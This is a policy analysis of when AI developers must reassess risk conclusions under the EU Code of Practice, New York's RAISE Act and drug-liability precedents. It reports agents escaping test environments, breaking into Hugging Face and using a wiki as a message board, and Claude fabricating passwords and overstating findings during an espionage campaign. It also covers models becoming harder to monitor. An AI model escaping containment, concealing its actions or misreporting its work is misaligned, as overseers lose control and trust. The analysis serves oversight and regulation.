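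The EU Code's grounds for updating a Model Report include evaluations whose external validity has been materially undermined, so this kind of finding can count. Whether it is material depends on how much the developer's conclusion relied on the affected tests. Anthropic had named this limitation in August, and its case against severe hidden misalignment did not rest on behavioural tests alone. The finding would have weakened the case far more for a developer that relied only on clean behavioural test results.

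### How findings reach developers and the public

The trial and AISI's report are public, so developers can read them, and the Commission's 2026 information requests also cover monitoring. Findings from inside a company are harder to obtain. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release miss risks from its earlier use inside the company, and that models' awareness of tests limits them further. An evaluator who can read the training records has some evidence about a model that doesn't depend on how it behaves when tested.

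Anthropic gave a team from METR such access in October 2026. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. This is a real improvement on the older terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but readers can't know about reviews that a company has blocked, so a veto can make the published reviews look more reassuring than the full set.

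The first report under the new access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to say this and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions removed almost nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

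In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Narrow redactions, no veto |
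| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of its monitoring planned | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
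| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publishes some findings |

The terms of an embedded evaluation affect what outsiders will eventually learn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team can report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which the group takes no payment. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive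 the full, unredacted findings.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting.

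Redaction affects the duty to reassess less for the company being evaluated than for other companies. If Transluce finds that an OpenAI test misses most deception, OpenAI learns this immediately, even if the public version omits it. Google might use a similar test and have as much reason to reassess its own conclusion, but it would not learn of the redacted finding. It is unclear whether a permanent redaction counts as blocking publication under the EU Code's 30-day limit. The ban on publishing results about internal models probably falls outside that rule, since the Code requires access only to released models.

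A finding can also reach the right people without leading them to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they carry little weight in decisions, and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This would help with reassessment, because a developer can't easily dismiss a finding as irrelevant if it shows that a numbered claim in its risk report is false.

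### How much one study should count

A developer can object that a single study is weak evidence, but the strength of that objection depends on what the study is supposed to establish. The objection is often right, because studies can have bugs, small samples or unusual participants. Reopening its conclusions after every preprint would also leave a company little time for other work.

AISI's nine bad runs out of 43 are enough to refute a claim that Mythos 5 doesn't take such actions under those conditions. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate was probably between 11% and 35%. If all 43 runs had been clean, the rate could still have been as high as about 7%. A claim that a model is safe applies to every situation in which it might be used, and a few dozen runs, or a few dozen beginners, cover very few of those situations. False reassurance about a biological weapon could also lead to many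 deaths, whereas a false alarm means some unnecessary testing and perhaps a few months of overcautious filters.

Suppose 6.6% of beginners in a laboratory trial succeed without AI. The trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, over three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If AI makes no difference, ruling out a doubling would take about 360 people in each group. A smaller trial could detect a larger effect. For example, if 25 of 76 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, few would doubt that the AI had helped.

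A developer whose conclusion assumes that its model gives beginners no real help should therefore reopen that conclusion if one careful trial with current models finds a doubled success rate. It shouldn't wait for a replication. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and a second trial would take at least as long. By then the developer would probably be selling a different model. A single credible result from a software test justifies only a check at first, because the developer can often repeat the test within days and then decide about a full reassessment using its own results.

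Giving alarming studies more weight also has a drawback. If reassuring results never count, safeguards can only get stricter, and filters that block harmless biology questions burden the people who do most of the world's useful biology. A reassuring result should count when it concerns the people in the threat scenario, when they had practice using current models, and when a second group has found the same. Even then, it supports relaxing only the assumption it tested. Two large trials showing that beginners gain nothing from the models could justify a smaller safety margin for beginners, but not a change in the assumptions about trained microbiologists.

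## Threat-intelligence reports about misuse

Threat-intelligence reports describe what attackers have already done with a model, whereas laboratory trials and safety tests estimate what people could do with one. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

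### What Claude did and where it failed

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the data. People chose the targets and approved the decisive steps, including the move from exploring a network to attacking it. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

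Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security professionals use to test networks, and their own software mainly connected those tools to Claude.

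### Criticism of the evidence

Security researchers soon objected that outsiders couldn't check the account. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which reports on intrusions usually include. These indicators can be traces of the attackers' tools or the computers they used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that anyone who finds the same traces can infer that the campaign has reached them too. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the account "90% Flex 10% Value".

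Others doubted that the campaign was new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf, according to CyberScoop. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the publication "a marketing stunt". According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, the campaign's few successes among dozens of attempts also count against the claim of a newly dangerous capability.

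Anthropic corrected an error in its summary the day after publication. The summary had overstated the request rate roughly a thousandfold, claiming thousands of requests per second when the attackers had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Three Anthropic employees gave a fuller answer on the techniques in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods. The median account had used 16, and several accounts rated as low-risk had used more than 30. The group still received the maximum risk score of 100 because it got Claude to link ordinary techniques into a whole operation. The three employees therefore largely agree with Beaumont about the techniques but disagree about how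 much that matters.

The low success rate is a weaker objection than it seems. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff can attack five to ten times as many targets, so they would break into as many organisations as before even if each attempt were only a fifth to a tenth as likely to succeed. Checking Claude's false claims may reduce that gain, and outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

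The missing indicators are a more serious problem for other developers, who could have used them to search their own records for the same attackers. But Anthropic notified "industry partners", so some of its rivals may have received more information than the public did.

### What Anthropic changed

In response to the campaign, Anthropic improved its filters for cyber misuse, began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks and accounted for the attack pattern in its cyber harm policies. The report mentions no new threshold or risk estimate.

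The June 2026 analysis also led to changes in safeguards. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all misuse. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 accounts used it to move through a network after breaking in. Anthropic updated its filters to detect behaviour seen in the highest-risk accounts. It also began blocking prohibited cyber requests in real time on its most capable models, and set up a verification programme for people whose defensive work resembles an attack.

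Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and gave other developers more reason for concern. The company had now found the methods seen in 2025 among "every class of actors we investigated". One Russian-speaking espionage group had targeted more than 20 organisations, and its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Attackers also used one stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. CyberScoop highlights another case, in which Chinese undergraduates ran what it calls an "exploit foundry".

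This time Anthropic included indicators of compromise. It wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards after each cyber case. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic's latest models also have stronger restrictions on biological research that could be used to make weapons.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards may have worked. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, Fable passes the cybersecurity requests it detects to a less capable model. But Fable 5 was generally available for only about two months of the period covered. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough, or used the newer ones without being caught. This evidence therefore justifies at most a small reduction in a risk estimate.

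It is harder to tell whether these reports changed anyone's risk conclusions. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards during the year. Both companies also faced new jailbreaks and had more capable models to protect, so the timing doesn't show that reports of misuse prompted these changes. OpenAI and Google may have considered the campaign and judged it immaterial without saying so.

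### How similar must a rival's model be?

OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU Code, under which serious incidents or near misses involving a similar model can be grounds for updating a Model Report. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". If the successful intrusions in the 2025 campaign were serious incidents, at least some of the failed ones were probably near misses, so a rival developer can't dismiss the campaign just because most of the intrusions failed.

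Suppose that the hypothetical developer's model solves 62% of a public set of hacking tasks, and that the Claude model used in the campaign solves 60%. Their capabilities are similar. Their affordances are probably similar too, even if the developer doesn't sell a coding agent. The attackers built their own framework from openly available parts, and they could probably have connected it to any capable model that customers can reach from their own software. Guru and colleagues also found no significant difference in risk between banned accounts that used Claude through its chat interface, through a coding agent or from their own software.

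Better filters don't make the developer's model dissimilar either, because the Code's definition of a similar model doesn't mention safeguards, though the stricter test for a "similarly safe or safer" model does. Training a model to refuse might count as changing its propensities, which the definition does cover, but adding a separate filter hardly would. The developer can still rely on its filters at the next step, when it asks whether its own justification has become materially weaker.

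If the developer's model solved 90% of the tasks, it would no longer be materially similar to one that solved 60%, so the Code's example wouldn't literally apply. But a more dangerous model shouldn't give its developer less reason to reassess. Under the general wording of Measure 7.6 it doesn't, because evidence that a weaker model can do most of the work of an intrusion is also evidence about a stronger one. This matters in practice, since the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report all involved its less capable models. If the developer's model solved only 20% of the tasks, the campaign would provide little evidence about its risk.

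Anthropic thought its 2025 findings probably reflected "consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", but acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude. A rival developer is better placed to check this educated guess, because it can search its own records for long automated attacks and test its model with similar open-source tools on a practice network.

The Code comes close to requiring the second of these checks. In a full assessment, a developer must test its model with the kinds of tools and software that it knows people use with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own. If it had tested the model only on single hacking tasks, without software to link them, the campaign would show that the test was too weak. A developer that doubted Anthropic's 80–90% figure would still have reason to repeat the test, because attackers now build such software,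 whatever the exact share.

### A new ability or a new user

Under the Code, the developer can't dismiss the campaign just because it showed only a new user of known abilities. The cyber risk that every signatory must assess includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing their impact, and the Code gives "attack scaling" as an example. Attackers who use familiar techniques with a fifth of the staff fit that description well.

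The reply is stronger if the developer had already accounted for such attackers, just as an expected jailbreak does not undermine the developer's justification.

| What the developer had assumed | What happened with Claude | Does this weaken the justification? |
|---|---|---|
| The model would not give attackers new techniques | Attackers mostly used existing tools | No |
| People would have to do most of the work in an intrusion | Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in 2025 | Yes, if the models are similar |
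| Only well-funded groups could run automated campaigns | Lone individuals were running them by September 2026 | Yes, from September 2026 |
| Only vetted customers could use a version with weaker filters | Attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks | Probably, unless the developer can detect stolen keys quickly |

In November 2025 Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could carry out large attacks of this kind, but its evidence concerned a well-resourced group. A rival could reasonably have kept the assumption in the third row then. By September 2026 Anthropic had cases of individuals carrying out such attacks. The later report gave developers that relied on this assumption a stronger reason to reassess, even though linking the steps of an attack was no longer a new ability.

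Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and made its own assessment of how much AI had helped the attackers. The report can therefore refute the claim that lone attackers can't run such campaigns, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they try or succeed. A developer whose risk estimate depends on those frequencies needs other evidence, starting with its own records.

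Even a blocked attempt can point to a kind of user that a developer had not considered. In one of the biological cases Ortutay describes, somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request. A person applying for research funding is probably a trained scientist, whereas the hypothetical developer has been worrying about a lone biology graduate. If it had never considered trained scientists, it should add them to its scenarios. They may need much less help, as with the microbiologists who lack only one step. Because the request was blocked, the case gives a rival no reason to think its own filters are weaker than it believed, and it is doubtful that a request stopped that early counts as a near miss.

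The Code sets a higher bar for reassessing a developer's framework than for updating a model report. Incidents or near misses with a similar model are grounds for a Framework assessment only if they probably indicate that the risk from one of the developer's own models is unacceptable. A developer may therefore have to update its report on one model after an incident at a rival without having to reassess its framework.

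### The same report under New York law

The RAISE Act has no rule about similar models, so a rival will have to respond to Anthropic's reports between yearly reviews only if its own framework requires it. That framework could lawfully limit its triggers to misuse of the rival's own models, or extend them to credible reports about comparable models.

Even a promise to respond to any new evidence of catastrophic risk might not cover the 2025 campaign. Under the New York State Senate's text, a cyberattack by a model counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The people behind the campaign approved its decisive steps, and Anthropic reported nothing close to the Act's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage.

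A rival developer could therefore argue that the campaign concerned a different kind of risk. I find this unconvincing as a judgement about the future, because the Act covers foreseeable risks, and attackers who leave 80–90% of the work to a model may soon leave all of it. But the Act doesn't require the rival to settle the question when the report comes out. Unless its own framework calls for a reassessment, the rival can wait until it next releases a model.

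## The European Commission's information requests of August to November 2026

In the EU, a developer that does not revisit a risk assessment after new evidence may have to explain why to the AI Office. The duty to assess systemic risks has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. By early December, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but it had not found that either company had failed to reassess.

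### What the AI Office can do

Four articles of the AI Act give the Commission its main powers over developers of general-purpose models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

| Article | Power | Known use on OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests about the summer's incidents |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
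| 93 | Order a developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million, far more than New York can seek under the RAISE Act.

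The Commission can also fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. This matters for reassessment because a developer needn't volunteer that it judged a paper immaterial, but it risks a fine if the AI Office asks and it misdescribes what it did. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to answer, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sends a second request before a company that hasn't answered faces a fine.

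The AI Office could use an evaluation to settle disputes that documents can't. If the hypothetical developer insisted that a newly published elicitation method would not raise its model's score, the Office could demand access to the model and test the method itself.

Before the Commission issues an order under Article 93, it usually holds a structured dialogue with the developer. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. For instance, a developer could promise to repeat its biology tests with the new method within 60 days. That would give at least one company a fixed deadline for responding to one finding, in place of the Code's vague "reasonable amount of time".

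### How outside research can reach the regulator

Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. Under Article 90 of the Act, the scientific panel, a group of independent scientists, can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

A simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, and the alert must include the developer's contact details, the relevant facts and a justification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model and request measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The developer would then have to assess and mitigate that risk, so outside research could create a duty to assess risk for a developer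 that previously had none.

The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes if everyone takes part. A universal jailbreak of a particular model would suit the procedure. A paper showing that multiple-choice tests poorly predict laboratory skills would be harder to fit, because it names no model or developer. Somebody would first have to show that a particular developer's conclusion depended on such tests, and outsiders often can't see that.

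Researchers may find it fairly easy to get the panel's attention. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter, as members, and most of the others work in academia. Panel members can raise research they already know without waiting to be approached.

The panel does not appear to have issued any qualified alert by early December 2026. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work mention meetings, advice and questions, but no alert. This isn't conclusive, because members sign a declaration of confidentiality, though a recital in the regulation that set up the panel says it should work transparently.

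The panel has influenced enforcement without issuing an alert. It contributed questions to the requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Contributing questions is quicker than organising a majority vote for an alert, but the AI Office has to invite the panel's help.

### The first requests

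The incidents behind those requests became public just before the new powers took effect. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public. An official quoted by Euronext left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

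Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Euractiv reported on 26 August only that the Commission had used its new powers "this week". The same day, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Most of those companies may have received no questions about severe risk. Euractiv links the figure of more than 30 to copyright requests, and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with some developers and did not send the safety request to all of them. By mid-September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed that there were separate requests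 on safety and copyright, but the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they take outside safety recommendations into account. The last question applies directly to published research, whether or not an incident has occurred. A developer can hardly answer it well without a procedure for reading new findings and deciding how to respond. If its answer describes such a procedure, the AI Office can later check whether the developer followed it when an important paper came out.

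### From incidents to risk assessments

More incidents came to light in September. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September outside researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The same day Regnier said the developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

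dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. On the same day, Virkkunen met the scientific panel to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found them insufficient.

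The Commission described its questions in more detail on 25 November. It had asked the companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices as a result. The panel contributed its questions after the meeting on 9 October. By then the press was already reporting requests to both companies, so the AI Office probably sent more than one set of questions.

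The Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to the news outlet Rapporteur, as cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The UK AI Security Institute's report on this subject came out in December, too late to have prompted the question, but other researchers had raised similar concerns.

### What the November questions can reveal

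When the Commission asked about changed risk assessments, it came close to asking whether the companies had met the Code's update duty. Anthropic had already publicly answered part of the question in August, when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk.

A company could also answer truthfully that it had changed nothing. That would not prove a breach, since a reassessment may lead to no changes. The AI Office would learn more by asking when the company reconsidered its conclusion, which premises it checked and why it still accepted them. A company that had done this work would have records to show. A company that had only strengthened its test environment could report many changes without having reconsidered the risk from its released models.

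The question about monitoring involves outside evidence more directly. Suppose the hypothetical developer had relied on reading its model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, and the AI Office then asked about research suggesting that this no longer works well. After receiving that question, the developer could not claim to be unaware of the research. If the findings materially weakened its justification, the time for updating its Model Report would have started by the day it received the question, and perhaps earlier.

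By contrast, most of the evidence about the escaped agents came from the companies. The AI Office learned of the two July incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its reaction doesn't show that it would pursue a jailbreak or a laboratory trial that a university had published. The RubyGems account is a partial exception because outside researchers published it, but it also concerned an actual attack.

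No formal proceedings had started by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent information requests and was still assessing the replies. Opening formal proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

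### Does the Act cover an escape during a test?

The AI Act exempts research activities, and both July incidents happened during testing, so the dispute is about whether the Commission can hold a company responsible under the Act for what a model does before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of this question. Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing outside the Act's scope because of the exemption.

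Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that developers must address. The Act therefore plainly covers the subject matter, but this doesn't settle whether the duty applies during internal research.

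The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by focusing on models already for sale. Suppose a developer's unreleased model escapes from a test, and the developer sells a closely related model in the EU. Even if the exemption covers the escape, what the developer learned from it may apply to the model on the market. The developer still has a duty to assess that model, even though the new evidence came from research. I think this is a stronger basis for a case than the security of the test, though the Commission would have to show that the two models were similar enough for the incident to matter.

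It would also have to show what the incident revealed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a separate group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers two explanations of the Hugging Face breach. The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

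If poor security were the only cause, OpenAI could fix the test environment, and its conclusions about released models might well still hold. But if the training methods were also at fault, every model trained in a similar way would be in question. The UN panel considers that possibility serious enough that OpenAI should at least have checked whether it undermines the reasoning for its released models. A rival that uses similar methods has reason to check its own.

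### Demands for fuller enforcement

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the European groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code fully. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its requests with its other powers as necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

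The letter also argues that the EU needs the capacity to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. This is a good argument in the case of reassessment. If a company writes that it considered a new finding and found its safety margin still adequate, the AI Office can check the written reasoning, but it may need to run its own tests to find out whether the margin exists.

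Such tests need people and access to models. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Office has some outside help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which by 10 September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel it to, so these tests don't show that the Commission has begun to use its own power to evaluate models.

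## Medicines and defective products: when published research counts as known

The European Commission has not yet decided a case about whether an AI developer wrongly ignored published research, but courts have settled many similar disputes about medicines. When a journal publishes a worrying study of a drug that a company has sold for years, someone has to judge whether the study adds to existing knowledge, whether it is strong enough to act on, and when the company should have acted.

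### The American rule on drug labels

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the exact text of a prescription drug's label, and the maker usually needs the agency's permission to change it. The federal regulation *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR) makes an exception for warnings. A maker can add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives its notice, if the change reflects "newly acquired information". The FDA can still reject the new text afterwards.

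A companion regulation, section 314.3, defines "newly acquired information" as information that the FDA has not received before and that reveals risks of a different type, or of greater severity or frequency, than earlier submissions did. It can come from new trials, reports of side effects or a new analysis of old data. The maker also needs reasonable evidence, though not proof, that the drug causes the harm. The FDA proposed writing both conditions into the rule on label changes because it feared that warnings about speculative hazards would distract doctors from the real ones (Federal Register, 2008).

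This rule only permits makers to act, but it has become a test of what they should have done. Patients who sue a drug company for failing to warn them usually rely on state law, and federal law overrides state law where a company can't obey both. The claim therefore fails if the maker could not have changed the label by itself, but it can go ahead if newly acquired information would have allowed the maker to add the warning. Under a 2019 precedent, the judge, not the jury, decides whether a particular study qualifies. If it does, the maker can still win with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the warning.

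### Twenty amputations

In April 2000 a physician assistant in Vermont injected Diana Levine with Phenergan, a drug for nausea. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned about injection into an artery, but it had no specific warning about pushing the drug straight into a vein, which is much riskier than using a drip. A jury awarded her $7.4 million. The manufacturer, Wyeth, appealed all the way to the U.S. Supreme Court, arguing in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that the FDA had approved the label and that nobody had pointed to any new information.

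The justices upheld the verdict. They reasoned that new analyses of data the FDA already has can count as new information, because "risk information accumulates over time". Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections. When Wyeth learned of the first, in 1967, it told the FDA, and the two together changed the label. As the amputations continued, the company could have analysed the accumulating cases and strengthened the warning.

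The U.S. Supreme Court therefore relied on an analysis that Wyeth could have done, rather than on a published study. The Court left unclear how much evidence is enough, partly because Wyeth had not argued at trial that it needed new information. But the decision makes it hard for a company to dismiss each report as already known and never analyze them together. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that has patched 20 jailbreaks one at a time. Perhaps none was surprising, but together they may show that universal jailbreaks are far more common than the risk conclusion assumed.

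Levine also introduced evidence that a competitor, Pfizer, had withdrawn another nausea drug from intravenous use decades earlier because it too had led to gangrene and amputations. The justices mentioned this only in a footnote, so the case gives little guidance on how much weight evidence about a similar product should carry.

### Studies that confirmed the label

Ten years later, in Gibbons v. Bristol-Myers Squibb, the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of claims by patients who had bled after taking the blood thinner Eliquis. The drug has carried warnings of serious and possibly fatal bleeding since its approval in 2012. The patients asserted that numerous later studies confirmed the bleeding problem. The court found this too vague because they had not explained how those studies showed different, worse or more frequent bleeding than the FDA already knew about.

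The appeals judges did not weigh the studies, since the patients had removed them from their complaints. The trial judge had examined nine reports and articles in an earlier lead case, and none of them had helped the plaintiffs:

- The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a drug-safety watchdog, had found that taking platelet inhibitors such as aspirin with any of several blood thinners tripled the odds of a haemorrhage. The Eliquis label already reported a trial in which major bleeding rose more than fourfold.
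- The same report left open whether tailoring the dose to each patient could make Eliquis safer. The judge considered this speculation.
- A study in the *British Medical Journal* found no significant difference between the newer blood thinners and warfarin, an older one, in the risk of strokes from blocked arteries. The label already stated that the rates were similar for Eliquis.
- A guide by Australian clinicians noted that nobody knew what level of the drug in the blood was safe for surgery. It otherwise agreed with the label's advice on when to stop taking Eliquis before an operation.

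A study can be recent, respectable and worrying without being new in the legal sense, because it is compared with what the company had already disclosed. A maker that describes a risk fully at the start therefore gains protection against later papers that confirm it. AI developers could have the same incentive to disclose risks fully. If a Model Report states that better elicitation might add 25 points to a test score, a later paper showing a gain of 20 points is no reason to reopen the report. That comparison isn't possible if the report mentions only "some uncertainty".

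### A draft with an unwelcome conclusion

The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, faced a harder case about Pradaxa, a blood thinner made by Boehringer Ingelheim. One of Pradaxa's selling points was that, unlike warfarin, it didn't require regular blood tests. After the drug was approved, company scientists led by Dr Reilly reanalysed the company's trial of more than 18,000 patients to see whether one concentration of the drug in the blood was best for everyone. If so, patients might need blood tests after all.

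In August 2011 Reilly warned an executive that the emerging conclusions were not the ones "currently wished for by marketing". A December draft put the best range at 40 to 215 nanograms per millilitre, with fewer than 20% of patients expected to fall outside it. Some company officials opposed publication. The final paper, submitted in June 2013, concluded that no single range was best for all patients.

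Betty Knight, who was 85 and had kidney disease, started taking Pradaxa in October 2011 and had a serious bleed in May 2013. She died later that year. Her children sued, and a jury awarded them $1.25 million for fraud. *Claude Knight v. Boehringer Ingelheim* (Quattlebaum, 2021) overturned the award.

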